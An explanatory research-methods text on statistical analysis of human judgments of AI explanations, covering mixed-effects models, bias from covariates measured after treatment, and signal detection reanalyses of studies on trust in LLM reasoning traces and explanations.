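Researchers who don't want an artificial mix of errors can show participants whatever explanations the models produce, as long as experts have labelled each one for correctness. They can then use the labels to adjust ratings for correctness, or to test how well participants' own judgments match the experts'.

### A model of the ratings

Suppose methods A and B each explain the same 100 questions, and participants rate the explanations on a seven-point scale. A suitable model of the rating that one person gives to one explanation is

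rating = β₀ + β₁ × method + β₂ × correct + β₃ × method × correct + participant + item + error

Here "method" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and "correct" is 1 if the experts labelled the explanation correct and 0 if they labelled it wrong. This is a mixed-effects model because the β terms are the same for all participants and questions, while the participant term varies by person and the item term varies by question.

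| Term | What it describes | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average rating of A's wrong explanations | 4.0 |
| β₁ | How much higher B's wrong explanations score than A's | +1.4 |
| β₂ | How much higher A's correct explanations score than its wrong ones | +2.0 |
| β₃ | How much the reward for being correct changes under B | −1.2 |
| Participant | How generous this person's ratings are, compared with the average | Varies |
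| Item | How highly explanations of this question score, compared with the average | Varies |
| Error | Everything else that affects this one rating | Varies |

With these values, A's wrong explanations average 4.0 and its correct ones 6.0, while B's average 5.4 and 6.2. An error therefore lowers A's average by 2.0 points and B's by only 0.8. The interaction, β₃, measures this difference. It would be negative if, for example, B's style made errors harder to notice.

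In this model, β₁ is the difference between the methods for wrong explanations, not the overall effect of the method. For correct explanations, the difference is β₁ + β₃ = 0.2.

### Terms for participants and items

Without a participant term, the analysis treats eight ratings by one person as if they came from eight people. Suppose we compare two methods, each person rates eight explanations from only one of them, and 30% of the variation in ratings comes from some people being more generous than others. Then 400 ratings from 50 people carry about as much information for the comparison as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 129 independent ratings. If each person rates both methods, differences in generosity largely cancel out.

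The item term matters because some questions are harder to explain well. When several people rate the same text, the model should also include a term for the text, since two explanations of one question can differ in ways not captured by the method or the label. If the standard deviation between texts by the same method is 0.5 points, a comparison of one text per method has a standard error of at least 0.71, however many people take part. With 20 texts per method, this part of the error falls to 0.16.

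### Total effect and effect at equal correctness

If method A is correct 90% of the time and method B 60%, as before, the ratings in this example average 5.80 for A and 5.88 for B. How much better people rate B than A depends on what the researcher holds constant.

| Comparison | Calculation | B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, errors included | 5.88 − 5.80 | +0.08 |
| Correct explanations only | 6.2 − 6.0 | +0.20 |
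| Both methods 90% correct | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.4 | +0.32 |
| Both methods 60% correct | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.4 | +0.68 |

A model without the correctness terms estimates the total effect. Adding them gives the effect at equal correctness, which has separate values for correct and wrong explanations because of the interaction. Researchers therefore need to report both values, or report an average and state what share of correct explanations they assumed.

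Leaving out only the interaction doesn't avoid this choice. An ordinary regression on 100 explanations per method would then give a difference of 0.42, which is the effect if both methods were correct about 82% of the time. Nobody chose that share, which results from how many correct and wrong explanations each method happened to produce.

The adjustment also depends on accurate labels. Style made no difference in the original 90% and 60% example, so the adjusted gap should be zero. If experts mislabel a tenth of the explanations, the adjusted gap will be about 0.28.

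Random assignment of participants prevents bias in the estimate of the total effect, but not in the estimate of the effect at equal correctness. If B gets mainly the easy questions right, its correct explanations will be easier to follow than A's, as in the earlier example of dropping failures. Comparing explanations of the same question removes most of this problem. A separate coefficient for each question is safer than the usual random item term, which assumes no relation between how highly a question's explanations score and how often they are correct.

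### Adjusting for trust measured afterwards

Fahland and colleagues adjusted for the trust that participants reported after reading the explanations. This adjustment can remove part of a method's effect or make one appear where there is none.

Suppose a separate group of 100 people reads each method's explanations. Half of each group are enthusiasts, who rate every explanation 6, and half are sceptics, who rate every explanation 4. The method has no effect on anyone's rating, but reading B's explanations leads half of the sceptics in that group to report high trust.

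| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who report high trust | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Sceptics who report high trust | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Average rating, everyone | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Average rating, high trust | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Average rating, low trust | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Among people with high trust, B seems to be 0.67 points worse, because its high-trust group includes sceptics and A's doesn't. In a regression that adjusts for trust, the estimated effect of B on ratings would be about −0.43 points.

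The remedy is to ask about trust in language models before participants see any explanations. Palod and colleagues measured familiarity this way. Before showing participants the AI's answer to each problem, they asked them whether they could solve it, so the explanation couldn't influence what they said.

The method also changes correctness, so adjusting for correctness carries a similar risk, which comes from the difficulty of the question rather than the participants' enthusiasm. But researchers can hold difficulty constant by using the same questions for both methods. They have no comparable way to give both groups the same person's trust after the fact. Expert labels also don't vary with a participant's mood, as trust ratings can.

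### Normalising by perceived correctness

Normalising ratings by perceived correctness, as Fahland and colleagues propose, can mislead even when two methods are equally correct. In the following invented example, readers find one method's assertive explanations clearer and more believable than another's cautious ones.

| | Assertive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Share that experts label correct | 80% | 80% |
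| Average clarity rating | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Average perceived correctness | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Clarity divided by perceived correctness | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Clarity minus perceived correctness | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Because the methods are equally correct, the clarity ratings need no adjustment for correctness, and the real difference is 0.6 points in favour of the assertive method. Dividing the ratings by perceived correctness, or subtracting it from them, reverses the order. Both penalise the assertive method for being believable, which is partly an effect of its style. A regression that included perceived correctness would have the same problem as one that included any other covariate measured after participants had seen the explanations.

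Showing participants the reference would help if it brought perceived correctness closer to actual correctness. But expert labels would still be the better way to adjust for correctness unless participants' answers matched them perfectly, in which case the answers would add nothing. Participants' answers are more useful as an outcome to compare with the labels.

### Hits, false alarms and the tendency to say "correct"

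When participants judge whether each explanation or answer is correct, their judgments fall into four groups.

| | Participant says "correct" | Participant says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say correct | Hit | Miss |
| Experts say wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct items that participants call correct. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong items that they call correct. An explanation that helps people tell right from wrong should raise H, lower F, or both. If it raises both H and F, it may only have made people more willing to say "correct".

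Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each item gives the reader a feeling of correctness, whose strength varies from item to item and follows a bell curve. Correct items produce a stronger feeling on average, and the reader says "correct" whenever the feeling passes a threshold. Discrimination (d′, or d-prime) is the distance between the average feelings for correct and wrong items, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

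d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell correct items from wrong ones. A negative c means they lean towards "correct". *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* uses the same convention for true and false statements about the brain. For scale, psychology students in that study averaged a d′ of 0.99 and trainee teachers 0.74.

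*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* works through an example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The hit rate H is 80% and the false-alarm rate F is 40%, so d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095 and c = −0.29.

If a more confident style lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation and leaves d′ unchanged, H rises from 80% to 91% and F from 40% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong items, the overall share of right judgments falls from 70% to about 66%. Someone who looked only at the correct items would still conclude that the new style helps.

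Psychologists have a similar account of why people are more likely to believe statements they have seen before. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Unkelbach assumed that repetition makes a statement easier to process and this ease shifts the response bias. If fluent explanations work the same way, we would expect them to change c more than d′.

### Five kinds of support for an AI's answer

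In their false-trust experiment, Palod and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the eight answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

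One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's reasoning trace, the text it had generated while working on the problem
- a summary of that trace
- an explanation arguing that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

The researchers' main outcome was false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. It differs from the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% in this study, but would have 10% with an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

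The paper doesn't report d′ or c, but its precision and recall are enough to estimate them. Recall is the hit rate, H. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so false trust is 1 minus precision. Because half the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate is F = H × (1 − precision) / precision. For reasoning traces, precision was 57.9% and recall was 76.0%, so F = 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 ≈ 55%.

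| What participants saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Supporting explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

By these estimates, reasoning traces improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations did, although the researchers conclude that only two-sided explanations improve it. The two conditions differ mainly in response bias. People who read traces were more willing to accept any answer, while people who read two-sided explanations were about as willing as those who saw only the answer.

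The researchers base their conclusion partly on the claim that only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, compared with the answer alone. Their own table of rates contradicts this. People who read summaries accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for the answer alone. Traces also meet the condition, though only by 0.2 points for wrong answers. (The paper's tables differ slightly from one another, but d′ for traces and two-sided explanations comes out the same from either set of figures.)

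These estimates are rough. If we treat every judgment as independent, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.19. The 0.38 difference in d′ between reasoning traces and the answer alone, in favor of traces, is then only 1.4 times its standard error. The 0.23 difference in c between traces and two-sided explanations is about 1.7 times its standard error. So the data fit a difference in response bias between these two conditions better than a difference in discrimination, but they don't firmly establish either.

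In the paper's mixed-effects regression, with terms for participants and problems, there was no difference in accuracy between traces and two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01). Accuracy was lower for the answer alone than for two-sided explanations (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.97). But even about 190 independent judgments per group would give a wider interval, roughly 0.48 to 1.08, and judgments by the same person are not independent, so the reported p-value of 0.032 is probably too small. The paper's simpler comparison gives an interval of −2.6 to +17.0 percentage points for the difference in accuracy.

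A difference in response bias can still matter in practice. Both conditions had 60.4% accuracy in the study, where half the answers were wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, readers of traces would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. Out of 100 answers, the trace readers would accept 7.5 more correct answers and 0.8 more wrong ones. Two-sided explanations would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as could well be true in medicine.

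After participants judged an answer, Palod and colleagues also asked them whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When participants found a trace helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers, and the published figures imply a d′ of only about 0.2. When they didn't, they had accepted 36%, with a d′ of about 0.8.

Someone who has just accepted an answer may call the trace helpful for that reason, so we can't conclude that helpful traces make people worse judges. The same problem affects the researchers' comparison of conditions among "helpful" responses, where two-sided explanations had the highest accuracy. Participants found 72% of two-sided explanations helpful and 57% of traces, so the responses being compared were selected differently, like the high-trust groups in the example of enthusiasts and sceptics.

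### Individual participants and pooled data

The d′ values in the table come from pooled judgments, as if one person had made them all. Pooling tends to understate discrimination when people differ in response bias. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1, but one is very ready to say "correct" (c = −1) and the other very reluctant (c = 1). Their hit rates are 93% and 31%, and their false-alarm rates are 69% and 7%. Averaging gives a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 38%, which correspond to a d′ of only 0.62.

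Calculating d′ for each person raises a different problem when people judge only a few items. A participant who accepts all four correct answers has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items in such cases. Four hits out of four become 4.5 / 5 = 90%. With the same correction for false alarms, a participant who judges all eight answers correctly gets a d′ of 2.56. Accepting one wrong answer would lower it to about 1.8, so individual scores from so few items are very imprecise.

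A mixed-effects model avoids both problems by estimating everyone's judgments together. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* used one for judgments of news headlines, with terms for participants and headlines. For explanations, the model could be

z(probability of saying "correct") = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × method + b₃ × truth × method + participant + item

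If "truth" is coded as +½ for correct items and −½ for wrong ones, then b₁ is d′ and b₀ is −c for method A. The method coefficient b₂ measures how much readier people are to say "correct" under B than under A, and the interaction b₃ measures how much better or worse they discriminate. The model can also let discrimination vary from person to person, as in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of similar headline studies.

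These interpretations change if the outcome is whether the participant was right instead of whether the participant said "correct". In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the model of participants' accuracy had a large interaction between having an explanation and the correctness of the AI's answer (β = −1.00, p < 0.001). This interaction mostly reflects response bias rather than discrimination, because an explanation that makes people agree with everything raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong.

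The size of the interaction between explanations and answer correctness depends on which outcome is analyzed. Based on the published percentages, explanations without sources raised the log-odds of agreeing by 0.56 for right answers and by 0.29 for wrong ones. If the outcome is agreement, the interaction is the difference, 0.27. If the outcome is accuracy, the effect for wrong answers changes sign and the interaction becomes 0.85.

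*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included such an interaction to account for this kind of bias. Its 693 participants read explanations while deciding whether texts were written by a person or an AI. A pilot study had suggested that some methods produced explanations that favoured the answer "human". Such explanations improve performance on human-written texts and reduce it on AI-written ones, even if they contain no useful information.

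### Calibration and discrimination gaps

Participants can also estimate the probability that an answer is right instead of giving a yes or no. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with the models' own confidence, the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

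In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, models that are all now outdated. The researchers measured two gaps between the people and the models.

- The calibration gap is about whether confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, their confidence is 30 points too high.
- The discrimination gap is about whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

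If a model is right 70% of the time, someone who says "70%" for every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate at all between correct and incorrect answers.

| | People's AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, these values correspond to a d′ of 0.32 to 0.37 for people and 0.94 to 1.10 for the models. People were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

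The choice of questions probably made the overconfidence worse. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have been overconfident for that reason alone. This doesn't explain the discrimination gap, although spreading out the models' confidence may have raised their AUC.

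In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Each question appeared about equally often in each version. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so length affected response bias and not discrimination. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

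Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two already matched. Both gaps narrowed, even though nobody had become a better judge of the subject, because the wording now carried information about whether the answer was right. So d′ describes how well people do with a particular set of texts, and it can rise because either the readers or the texts have improved.

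The correctness labels in this study apply only to the answers. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. The short, confident version of the explanation includes the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions", when it is momentum that is conserved. A participant who spotted this error and lowered their confidence would have counted as worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Studies of explanations need a second label for the explanation, so that researchers can tell a distrusted answer from a faulty explanation.

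### Agreement and recovery on a law test

Steps like these require participants to give a "correct" or "wrong" verdict. When participants choose their own final answer instead, researchers can count how often participants follow right advice and how often they correct wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) with ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The participants were 80 university students, 20 in each condition.

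Agreement is the share of questions on which participants chose the AI's answer when it was right. Recovery is the share on which they chose the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
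| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised both rates, which a greater readiness to agree can't explain. The gain in recovery over the answer alone is about 2.7 times its standard error if we treat the responses as independent. The gain in recovery over expert explanations is less certain, at about 1.5 times its standard error. The paper reports the same test statistic (22.30) for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error.

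These explanations may have done so well because of the prompt. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option and showed participants the unedited output. When the AI chose the wrong option, its comments could still contain useful points about the right one, so the explanations were more like two-sided explanations than arguments for a single answer.

We can't calculate d′ from these figures, because the recovery rate doesn't give us the false-alarm rate. A participant who rejects the AI's wrong answer but picks another wrong one has noticed the error without recovering from it. Some of the agreement and recovery will also come from students who would have answered correctly anyway, and we can't tell how much because the study had no group that worked without the AI.

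In an experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found a different pattern. People who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest recovery of any condition. People who saw another model's probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.055 for recovery), and the conditions used different puzzles. The researchers asked Claude only for the logic behind the best choice, so readers who doubted Claude's choice had no comments on the alternatives.
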